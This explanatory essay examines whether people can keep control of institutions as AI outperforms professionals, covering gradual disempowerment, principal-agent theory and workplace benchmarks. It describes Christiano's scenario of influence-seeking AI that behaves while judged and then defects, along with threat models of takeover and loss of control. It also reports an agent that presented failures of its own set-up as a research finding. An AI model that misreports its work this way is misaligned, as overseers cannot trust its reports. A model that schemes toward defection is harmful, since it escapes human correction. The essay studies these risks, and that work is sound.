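# Whether humans can keep control of institutions when machines know more than people in every profession

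## The argument and its premises

The people who run governments and firms each know only a fraction of what the work requires. A minister relies on economists, lawyers and engineers, and the head of a company relies on accountants, designers and sales staff. Since about 2019, several artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued that if machines come to know more than people in every one of these professions, the people in charge may no longer be able to make sure that a government or a firm does what people want.

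In a hypothetical pensions ministry, machines draft the regulations, forecast their cost and advise the minister which to choose, all better than any official could. The minister reads a summary, also written by a machine, and signs. A freight company uses similar machines to set prices, negotiate contracts and decide which depots to close, and its directors approve the plans because earlier plans made money. Nobody has broken a rule or lost their position. But if the regulations slowly came to favour something other than pensioners, or the company's plans began to shift costs onto people who had no way of noticing, it is hard to say who in either organisation would find out.

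An institution is a lasting organisation with rules and offices, here mainly a government body or a firm. Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. Many people in an institution are both. The pensions minister, for example, is an agent of the voters and a principal to the officials. In the imagined ministry, machines have replaced the officials as the minister's agents. The minister keeps formal authority (the recognised right to decide) even if real authority (actual influence over the decision) has moved.

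Alignment means how far a system does what certain people want. AI researchers mostly use the word for AI systems, and the people they mean are the developers or users. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest version of the argument, also uses it for governments and economies, where the people are the public at large. An institution can be misaligned with the public even when its AI systems are aligned with their users. For example, a machine may carry out a minister's every instruction in a ministry that treats pensioners badly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) starts from the same problem and calls for work on both AI systems and the institutions that coordinate them.

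### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Machines come to outperform people in most professions.
2. Competition makes institutions replace human knowledge with machine knowledge, and quickly.
3. People who know less cannot reliably check those who know more.
4. Institutions serve people partly because they need people.
5. Governments and firms cannot repair this loss in each other.

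The conclusion is that neither governments nor firms can ensure that what they do stays aligned with human interests.

People hold institutions to their interests in two ways. Explicit control is deliberate steering, for example by voting, suing or giving orders. Implicit control is the influence people have because an institution cannot work without their labour, taxes, purchases or obedience. The first three premises together describe a threat to explicit control, because people gain little control by giving orders if they cannot tell whether a machine carried them out. The fourth premise concerns implicit control, which fades as machines take over the work, and the fifth rules out outside help.

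The word "ensure" makes the conclusion much weaker than a prediction of disaster. A ministry staffed by machines might serve pensioners well for decades, and the conclusion would still hold if nobody could have corrected the ministry had it served them badly. A record of good results is therefore not enough to refute the conclusion.

Machines could outperform people in a profession without replacing them, so the first two premises need separate evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes wide automation of cognitive tasks as likely, but economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. The argument that machines will replace people rests on competition. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), even a company that would prefer to keep its human staff might have to replace them to keep up with more automated competitors. Kulveit and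 colleagues extend the point to supervision, arguing that companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose ground to those willing to give it up, and that governments face the same pressure from other governments. A firm can also copy a machine for the price of the computing power, while each human expert takes years to train. The speed of replacement matters to the argument because people would have time to build new checks if it were slow.

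*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sketches a firm partway through this change. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) People state what they want, machines carry it out, and a shrinking group of people is responsible for the results. The third premise is about this group, and it requires only that the machines know more than these people do, not that the machines are malicious. A freight director who cannot follow the reasons for closing a depot can still look at next quarter's profit, but that checks only a result someone thought to measure.

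Voters face a similar problem, because much of what they understand about policy comes from their jobs. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) models this using a port as an example. If machines take over inspections, the remaining workers coordinate the port and understand a good deal about it, but if machines take over coordination, the remaining workers have narrower jobs and understand less, even though every displaced worker has found a new job. Under one of the model's assumptions, output is the same either way, so a planner could raise the public's knowledge without reducing output. This is somewhat reassuring for governments, since which tasks go to machines first is a choice, but less so if firms choose, because they may favour a different use of AI than a planner would.

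The fourth premise is the least familiar. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and a firm has reason to please its workers and buyers. Kulveit and colleagues remark that it is hard to recognise how important this dependence is because nobody has ever seen it absent. For the same reason, there is little direct evidence for the premise, and its defenders have to reason from partial cases like rentier states, which are funded mainly by sources such as oil revenue.

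The fifth premise concerns the natural reply to this argument, which is that governments regulate firms, voters discipline governments, and a failure in one place meets resistance in another. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. First, the influence of one system on another does not inherently favour human interests. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Second, protecting people from one system can leave them more exposed to another. If a government taxes automated firms and supports citizens who no longer earn, those citizens come to depend on the state just as it has less need of them. Third, the incentives to replace people apply to every system at once, so there may be no unaffected system left to correct the others. *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, from CSET, a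 research centre at Georgetown University, supports part of this. It argues that machines amplify the powers of bureaucracies and markets, and that all three pose similar problems of control. That is a reason to expect trouble in several places together, but it does not show that regulation must fail.

### Where the argument comes from

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early and influential version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). The paper describes two ways for things to go wrong that differ from the stock image of a malicious machine catching its makers by surprise.

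In the first scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", institutions pursue what they can measure instead of what people want. Trial and error works well for goals that people can easily measure over a short time, and machine learning lets them try many more strategies. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, so institutions get better and better at reducing the reports. In this scenario, police forces bring down complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has changed something. People correct the measures for a while, until this becomes too hard for human reasoning and machines take over that job as well. Christiano compares the early stages to corporate lobbying and ordinary principal-agent problems,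 and suspects that there may be no single point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second story is more violent. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because such systems have good reason to perform well while people are judging them. They would behave until a war or some other shock left people unable to recover from their defection. Leaders might then have authority but no control, like a military commander whose orders are ignored. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers were concluding that no robot armies were involved, and Christiano agreed that such armies are an important part of the second story. So only the first story describes failure without a coup. Both stories assume that people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users intend. Christiano's median expectation in the same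 exchange was that people would manage this well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Other writers emphasized the competition around the machines more than the machines themselves. Critch and Russell (2023), whom Kulveit and colleagues cite as a forerunner, described automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because it is faster. In their scenario, these companies eventually form a closed loop with no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

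Kulveit and colleagues then made the general case in six core claims. Large societal systems such as governments and economies are now fairly well aligned with what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will remain so. They stay aligned through deliberate human acts, such as voting and consumer choice, and through their reliance on human labour and thought. If that reliance shrinks, people lose some of their ability to align the systems by either means, and the systems may drift away from what people want. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others. Finally, if the systems become increasingly misaligned, especially together, people are likely to end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence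 outcomes and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, describes this process, a slow loss of human influence without any sudden seizure of power by machines. Its emphasis differs from that of the five premises. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly that institutions drift because they can do without people, and they give much less space to the difficulty of checking work one does not understand, which is central to the third premise. They also treat culture as a third system beside the economy and the state. They call the outcome an existential catastrophe, which is a much stronger claim than "cannot ensure", and a reader can accept all five premises without accepting it.

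The idea has recently spread from the specialist literature to the general press. In October 2026 the reporter Shaun Raviv covered gradual disempowerment in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, quoting one researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". On 1 December Marshall (2026) wrote in a TIME opinion piece, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, that the world is approaching a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines.

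### Sudden takeovers and power grabs

Two better-known worries about AI and power are easy to confuse with this one. One is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems act against people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classifies this as "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control. It also describes a "passive" kind, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems and the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. The imagined pensions ministry is an example of the passive kind. It loses control through a long series of signatures that each looked reasonable, without an adversary or a single decisive day. Kulveit and colleagues stress that a society can lose control this way even while every AI system follows its instructions.

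Researchers have studied passive loss of control less than the active kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, by January 2025 they had given the most attention to active loss of control that nobody intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published that October, still confines its survey to that category. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as a form of loss of control. It judges that current systems cannot yet bring about loss of control, but this judgement concerns their ability to undermine control, which is poor evidence of how much oversight an institution such as a ministry still exercises.

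In a power grab, a few people use AI to take control of a state or an economy, and they remain in charge of the machines. The historian Jill Lepore's warning of an "artificial state" that serves technology elites, reported in Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026), is closer to this worry. If the five premises are true, the elites risk losing control too, because a president or chief executive who cannot check the machines is in the same position as the pensions minister.

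Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI-enabled coups, doubts this step. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, his rough notes on the Kulveit paper, he accepts that states may lose interest in citizens whose labour has no value. But he sees no reason why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies should lose power too, unless the AI systems are themselves misaligned. He allows that all humans could lose power even with AI alignment solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If he is right, the slow process is real and ends in rule by a few. Institutions would then be aligned with some humans, and whether the conclusion still held would depend on whose interests count as "human interests".

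### Where the counterarguments strike

Different objections target different premises. The oldest is that people have always controlled experts who knew more than they did. Patients sue surgeons and cabinets dismiss generals without mastering surgery or war. This objection rejects the third premise, and if it succeeds, the first two can be true without threatening human control. To answer it, a defender of the argument has to show that the old methods relied on something that machines remove, most obviously a second human expert who could tell the patient that the first had made a mistake.

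Davidson disputes the same premise on different grounds. He argues that leaders with well-aligned AI systems could ask truthful assistants where current policy was heading, and would learn of a coming loss of control in time to prevent it. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the Kulveit paper, answers in an interview with Rob Wiblin that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user would not stop the competitive race to the bottom. If so, the minister may be well warned and still be unable to act alone. The dispute then concerns the second and fifth premises, specifically how strong the competition is and how hard it would be for a handful of governments and companies to agree. Davidson thinks so few parties could agree fairly easily.

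Davidson also contests the fourth premise. He argues that wages may vanish, but people would still own the capital and receive its income, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Firms would also still need human customers after they stopped needing human workers. He concedes that by default the owners would be a small fraction of humanity, so these factors would protect humans as a group much better than they would protect most people.

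Another group of critics expects institutions to adapt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) draws on sociology to argue that gradual accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and so depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People organise, strike and change their minds about technologies, and countries go different ways. This counts against the second premise, that replacement will proceed unhindered, and against the fifth. Christiano did foresee popular movements for reform, but he expected them to be poorly aimed, and he expected states that substantially slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička argues that more futures are possible than the gradual accounts allow. This is a reason for less confidence in the conclusion, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed or which future is likely.

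One last reply could accept all five premises but dispute that losing control is bad. Davidson points out that human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, and that it might be a grave mistake to withhold control from AI systems that are aligned with people and better at the job. Anyone who argues this still has to explain how people would know that the systems were aligned before handing over control. If the third premise is true, people could not find out by checking the systems' work.

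## What it means for people to control an institution

People control an institution to the extent that they can get it to act differently when they want it to, and can tell whether it has. This control always belongs to particular people and covers particular matters. Pensioners, for example, may have some control over the level of the state pension but none over the software that pays it.

### Four things that resemble control

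Holding the title is the easiest thing to mistake for control. In 1380 the founding emperor of China's Ming dynasty abolished the post of chief minister so that he could hold all executive power himself. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how a body of secretaries then began attaching a proposed reply to each report from the provinces, because no one person could deal with them all. Only the emperor could approve or rewrite the replies. But approving a draft took a stroke of the brush and rejecting it meant working through the matter again, so in practice the draft became the decision. A history of the dynasty records that "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". Niu uses the case to illustrate a mechanism that could recur when AI systems draft documents for officials. The case doesn't show how often the emperors would have decided differently if they had done the work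 themselves.

Being consulted is also different from having control. A ministry can invite pensioners to comment on a draft regulation, publish every comment and then adopt the draft unchanged. The pensioners have some control only if their comments could have changed the regulation.

An institution can serve people well without being under their control. If a ministry raises pensions every year, as pensioners wish, it may be responding to them or acting for other reasons. The difference would appear only if the pensioners came to want something else. In the most extreme economic scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people resemble cattle on an industrial farm, fed and sheltered by systems they neither understand nor influence. Kinder treatment would improve the cattle's lives without giving them any control over the farm.

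Finally, people may be able to explain a decision without having had any say in it. A government spokesman can accurately explain why the retirement age went up, even if he played no part in raising it. Machines might give a minister a clear explanation of every regulation, which would help the minister answer questions in parliament. But it would help the minister control the next regulation only if the minister could use it to change something. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes a similar gap, in which people who supervise intelligent systems can stay technically "in-the-loop", or legally liable for the results, without being able to influence what the systems do.

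### Explicit and implicit control

Unlike voters and litigants, people who exert implicit control over an institution need not intend to steer it. A freight company that depends on its drivers has to offer shifts that they will tolerate, even if no driver has ever complained. If the drivers came to want shorter shifts, some would leave and the company would have to respond, whether or not the drivers understood its plans.

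Implicit control is imprecise, however. The company can learn a good deal about its shifts and pay from whether the drivers are willing to stay, but almost nothing about whether it should close a depot in a town where none of them live. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless suspect that implicit control does more than elections to keep states in line with their citizens' interests, because states need most people to comply voluntarily even to collect taxes and keep order. They similarly argue that ordinary work and purchases affect the economy far more than boycotts do.

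Some kinds of explicit control also depend on implicit control. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works because the employer needs the strikers' work. A union could still call a strike at a fully automated depot, but it would not delay the lorries.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows how a principal can keep the right to decide while an agent's choices prevail. In the paper's model, a principal employs an agent to find a good project among several that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that neither party would choose at random. The principal's favourite project would bring the principal a benefit *B*. The agent has a favourite too, perhaps because it is easier to carry out or would help the agent's career. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal can expect α*B*, where α, which is above 0 and at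 most 1, measures the congruence between the two parties' interests. In a simple version, α is the probability that both favour the same project, and the principal gains nothing when they differ.

Both parties then investigate. The principal learns what every project would bring with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Either of them may also learn nothing. There are three possible results:

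- With probability *E*, the principal learns the answer, picks the project that suits the principal best and gets *B*.
- With probability (1−*E*)*e*, only the agent learns the answer. The principal approves the agent's proposal and can expect α*B*.
- With probability (1−*E*)(1−*e*), neither learns anything and no project goes ahead.

The principal therefore expects *EB* + (1−*E*)*e*α*B* before subtracting the cost of investigating. An ignorant principal still has the right to refuse the proposal, but would get nothing or risk something worse by refusing. Aghion and Tirole say the agent then has real authority without formal authority.

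Suppose a minister learns the answer 60% of the time and the officials learn it 70% of the time. The officials' choice prevails when they know the answer and the minister doesn't, which happens in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of cases. Now suppose machines replace the officials and learn the answer 99% of the time, in a field so difficult that the minister learns it only 10% of the time. The machines' choice prevails in 0.9 × 0.99 = 89% of cases. The effect on the minister's payoff depends on α.

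| | Agent's choice prevails | Principal's payoff if α = 0.9 | Principal's payoff if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.7 | 28% | 0.85*B* | 0.74*B* |
| *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.99 | 89% | 0.90*B* | 0.55*B* |

The minister loses the same amount of control in both columns, but ends up slightly better off when the machines' aims are close to the minister's and much worse off when they are further away. The two effects cancel out when α is about 0.82. These numbers are only illustrations, and they leave out the effort a minister saves by investigating less. But the example shows that people can lose control of an institution and be served either better or worse, so evidence about how much control they have does not settle how well they are served, or vice versa.

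The model also shows why a sensible principal might give up control. The value to the principal of becoming better informed is proportional to (1−α*e*)*B*. When α is 0.9, this expression falls from 0.37*B* to 0.11*B* as the agent's chance of learning the answer rises from 70% to 99%. The principal therefore has less reason to investigate when the agent is more knowledgeable or more trustworthy. But the model takes α as given, while a real minister has to guess it. A minister who believes that α is 0.9 will study less, and if it is actually 0.5, the extra study might have revealed the mistake.

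Two features of the model may not apply when the agent is a machine. Aghion and Tirole found that a principal can gain by knowing less, because subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them put in less effort. In their model, a firm even benefits from giving managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise. Machines presumably do not reduce their effort when they expect to be overruled, so this reason for leaving staff alone is much weaker for them. The basic model also assumes that the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. This is generous to an agent nobody can check, and it makes approving proposals unread look safer than it may be.

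*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to firms that buy advice from AI systems, and also considers the vendor's role. Managers can change the instructions they give a system and how they use its answers, but not how the vendor trained it. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, in which a developer trains a model towards chosen values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Across 20 business decisions with two options each, the trained version was much less able to switch its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to do so. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more rigid. Alignment training also changed how the models ranked the interests of different stakeholders, but did not make them neutral.

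The evidence on commercial models is indirect, because outsiders cannot test the versions from before this training. Managers can still ignore the advice, and a firm that trains its own model would avoid the problem. But in other firms, some of the real authority that managers lose may go to the vendor, which is not responsible for the firm's decisions.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers took up the question of control because of a debate about weapons. By 2015 several governments and campaign groups were demanding that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, but nobody had a detailed account of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give one that would also cover civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

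Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that a person can be involved in a process without controlling it. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to the result, but has neither the information nor the options needed to control it. They borrow from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, recognise a good reason to go out, and still be unable to. The behaviour comes from the person's own mind but does not respond to the person's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a machine's behaviour can likewise fail to respond to the reasons of the people involved in it.

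They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. It concerns what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Its answers were good, but it was relying on snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A ministry's machines could go wrong in the same way if they had learned to produce regulations that attract few complaints, and most such regulations happened to be good for pensioners.

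The tracing condition requires that responsibility for what the system does lead back to at least one person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) specifies that someone involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for its actions. This person need not be at the controls when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility goes back to an earlier decision to drink before driving. With complex machines, it may go back to a designer or an inspector.

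The two accounts differ on whether people control a perfectly loyal machine. If its proposals always prevail, then in Aghion and Tirole's terms it holds all the real authority. Under the tracking condition, the same machine may be under human control, as long as its proposals would change whenever the minister's reasons did. Much of the case for handing decisions to aligned machines depends on preferring the second view. Tracing is then the harder condition to meet, because someone still has to understand the machine. That person need not follow every decision, though. An engineer might know how reliable a drafting system is and where it tends to fail without being able to write a pensions regulation.

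Even tracking people's reasons is demanding, because they have reasons at several levels. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* draws on a distinction between reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send a particular draft today, and the longer-term purposes behind it. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly without serving those purposes. A minister might get every regulation exactly as requested, and find after ten years that the pension system no longer does what the minister entered politics to achieve.

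The account also leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control when it follows the reasons of a designer or legislator rather than those of its user, and that such a system can pursue bad goals. A secret police force that responded faithfully to a dictator could therefore meet the tracking condition, depending on whose moral reasons count. Meaningful human control is at most part of what people need if institutions are to serve human interests in general.

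### A practical test

People can test their control of an institution by asking whether they can find out what it is doing, refuse it, reverse it once it has happened, and replace whoever does it. This is more practical than asking whether the institution would respond to reasons that nobody has had yet, which is hard to observe.

The test is what people could do without intolerable consequences, whether or not they often do it. Aghion and Tirole warn against simply counting how often principals overrule their agents, because agents drop proposals they expect to be rejected. If a minister never rejects a draft, the officials may know what the minister will accept, or the minister may have stopped reading the drafts.

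The power to refuse, reverse or replace is of little use to people who do not know that anything is wrong. Niu gives the example of China's Tang dynasty, whose emperors began using palace eunuchs to send military orders quickly. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports reached the throne first. If news of a famine arrived only after the emperor had approved a campaign, it could not affect the campaign, even though nobody had falsified it. Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu attributes this to governments absorbing failures internally, where the public does not see them, but these governments may simply have fewer failures. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, so it is only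 weak evidence that the public is losing sight of what governments do.

Reversing a decision can be possible but rarely worthwhile. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent act without prior approval but can step in later, much as a legislature can impeach a president or investors can take over a badly run company. Stepping in causes some loss of its own, so the principal does it only when the mistake would cause a larger one. That is reasonable in each case, but many small losses could go uncorrected and add up to a large one.

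When machines draft a ministry's regulations and the minister signs them, the minister can still decide whether a regulation takes effect, but has much less influence over what it contains. The minister can decline to sign, repeal a regulation or cancel the contract for the machines. But everything the minister reads about the regulations is a machine's summary, and Aghion and Tirole show that principals are more likely to approve proposals unexamined when they are overloaded or the decision is urgent. Refusing a draft leaves the ministry without a regulation unless someone else can write one, and replacing the machines means finding another supplier, whose machines will have limits of their own.

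Part of this is already true of ministers. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. The relevant comparison is therefore with a busy minister who also signs most of what their human officials write.

A small shareholder does badly on all four questions. Shareholders in a large company usually have formal authority over only a few matters, such as mergers and the election of directors, and one small holding rarely changes a vote. A small holding also gives its owner little reason to investigate the company's decisions. Someone with 0.001% of the shares loses $1,000 from a decision that costs the company $100 million, so it makes no sense to spend $2,000 investigating it. The shareholder can sell to protect their own money, but this doesn't change what the company does unless many others sell too.

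Shareholders acting together are in a better position. In Aghion and Tirole's model, spreading ownership usually weakens supervision because each owner leaves the work to the others, but the result can reverse if everyone can do a little checking with little effort. If each of 500 owners has an independent 1% chance of noticing a problem without effort, the chance that at least one notices is over 99%. That helps only if whoever notices can convince the rest. Individual shareholders, like individual voters, may therefore have almost no control over an institution they control quite well as a group.

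The British monarch has nearly the opposite problem to the minister. Monarchs are well placed to find out what the government is doing, since they receive its papers and regularly meet the prime minister, but they have no practical way to stop it. Every bill needs Royal Assent to become law, but no monarch has withheld it since 1708, according to the Institute for Government's *The monarch, royal family and parliament*. The monarch dissolves parliament only when the government asks. A monarch last dismissed a government in 1834, when William IV removed Lord Melbourne, and Hazell and Morris (2019) report a view that the episode undermined the Crown. The Institute for Government's *Future challenges for the monarchy* (2023) concludes that King Charles has very little autonomy as head of state.

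### How monarchs lost their power

The British monarchy has become a disputed example in the debate about AI. Davidson expects the people with formal power over states to keep it if AI systems are aligned. In a comment on *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit asks why formal power should continue to bring real power, and points out how much is done in Britain in the name of His Majesty the King. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs around the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in these duties and could spend the proceeds. The authority is still named for the king, but he no longer has much say in what it collects.

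Another commenter objects that British monarchs lost their power through violence and the fear of it, rather than through a subtle process. Charles I was executed after defying parliament, and James II was deposed. Later, the American colonies broke away in a violent revolution and the French executed Louis XVI. The commenter argues that British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. The true parallel, in the commenter's view, would be AI systems violently seizing some countries while others surrendered, which is much closer to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

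The objection is strong for the monarchy's main powers, but it does not explain how the monarchy lost the last of them. As Hazell and Morris describe, George V could still persuade Ramsay MacDonald to lead a National government in 1931. The monarch also kept a little discretion when a prime minister left office between elections, as in 1955 and 1963, because the Conservative Party did not yet elect its leaders. That discretion disappeared without a war or a revolution once the party began to do so. The monarchy therefore supports Kulveit's point that a title does not guarantee power, but it is poor evidence that a ruler can lose nearly everything without force. The Ming emperors are a closer parallel for losing power through paperwork.

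In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud describes kings who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's notes replies that medieval kings depended heavily on their nobles, who could remove a king they disliked enough. If so, kings had less power to lose than their titles suggested. Much of the power they did lose went to politicians whom voters could later dismiss, so other people gained some of the control that kings lost. A transfer of power to machines need not benefit anyone in this way.

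Duvenaud's other example is the English aristocracy, whose share of the country's wealth shrank without a political revolution or the seizure of its estates. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth that industry created.

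## Machines that outperform professionals, and whether they replace them

The claim that machines outperform professionals can mean several things. A machine may be better at single tasks or at a whole job, and it may beat the average practitioner or the best one. It may work alone or need a person to work with it. Its advantage may be limited to work that someone can score.

Each of these differences would matter in the pensions ministry. If machines draft regulations well but cannot manage a reform from start to finish, officials still have to manage it. If machines beat most officials but not the best, the ministry can keep a few excellent people to check the drafts. If every machine needs an official to work with it, the ministry keeps employing people who understand pensions. Machines that are better only at tasks someone can score, such as forecasting next year's spending, may still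 be poor at judging whether a regulation is fair.

### How well machines do professional work

Machines do best on single tasks with clear instructions. In GDPval, a test from OpenAI, experienced professionals compare a machine's finished work with that of someone in their own occupation. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o won or tied 12.4% of the comparisons, GPT-5 38.8%, GPT-5.2 70.9% and GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1%. The newsletter likens this improvement to an intern becoming a senior manager. But a manager also has to work out which tasks need doing, and GDPval doesn't test this because it supplies the tasks. A tie with one professional is also weak evidence of how a machine compares with the best people in the field.

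Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the leading models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the successors to both. None met the standard for employees, even though the two newest models lead Epoch's own index of general capability.

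Epoch's staff presumably know how to use these models as well as anyone, so clumsy use probably doesn't explain the failures. But the scores understate what the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, its scores will always make them look less capable than an employee.

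GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November, is harder. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design and hardware design. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The scores are low partly because the law and finance tasks normally earn no credit for partly correct work, and because safety filters stop the leading models from attempting some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. SemiAnalysis deliberately chose fields where the strongest models would be most valuable and left out government, so GDPx offers little direct guidance about a ministry. It also has no medical tasks. GDPval includes nursing, but its tasks end in a document rather than in the treatment of a patient.

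Other testers have tried to simulate more of a whole job. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour days, in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%. How close a machine is to doing a whole job therefore depends heavily on which model a firm buys. In July, before the current models came out, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported on a UC Berkeley test in which agents completed about a quarter of real work tasks.

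| Test | What counts as success | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work at least as good as a professional's, on a specified task | 74.1% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | Towards AI |
| Epoch's own tasks, October 2026 | Share of an employer's requirements met | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Hong and colleagues |
| GDPx, November 2026 | Very hard tasks in eleven fields, some of them all-or-nothing | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Kan and colleagues |
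| ORGWorld, December 2026 | A complete simulated workday | 69.6% (Fable 5.2) | EconoTimes |

These scores are not comparable with one another, and none of them measures how much of a profession machines could take over. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their 65% that way, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take people most of their time.

### Where people still lead

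Individual mistakes are more informative than average scores. For *DAYJOB* (2026), Surge AI, a company that sells data for training and testing models, built 50 simulated tax cases with messy and conflicting records. In one, a client named Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it did not mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A good accountant would have told her this without being asked.

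Hong and colleagues found similar lapses. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models rather than a fault in its own set-up. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, while a human designer made a simple one. The models generally did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

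People therefore still have an advantage in noticing what nobody has told them to look for, which is a valuable skill for anyone who supervises an institution. An official who checks only whether a draft pension regulation follows the minister's instructions would miss something like Anna's deadline.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had predicted something like this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They argued that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of the law, which language models are very good at, and a lawyer preparing a court filing has to choose a strategy that other good lawyers might disagree with. The newer tests partly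 address this criticism because they involve messier work. The models score lower on some of them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the scores are rising quickly. The best score on GDPx rose from 12% on the day the test was released to 19.3% less than four weeks later. In an earlier trial at Epoch, in February, the AI had failed every task.

Some machine results are already beyond any human practitioner. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the use of AI at work, calls the model "jagged AGI" because its abilities are so uneven (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026). The same generation of models can solve problems that had defeated every physicist and still fail to meet an ordinary employer's standard, so machines are not simply overtaking ordinary professionals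 first and the best ones later. A ministry could not rely only on its cleverest officials to check the machines' work, since the machines might surpass them in analysis and still miss a deadline that a junior clerk would catch.

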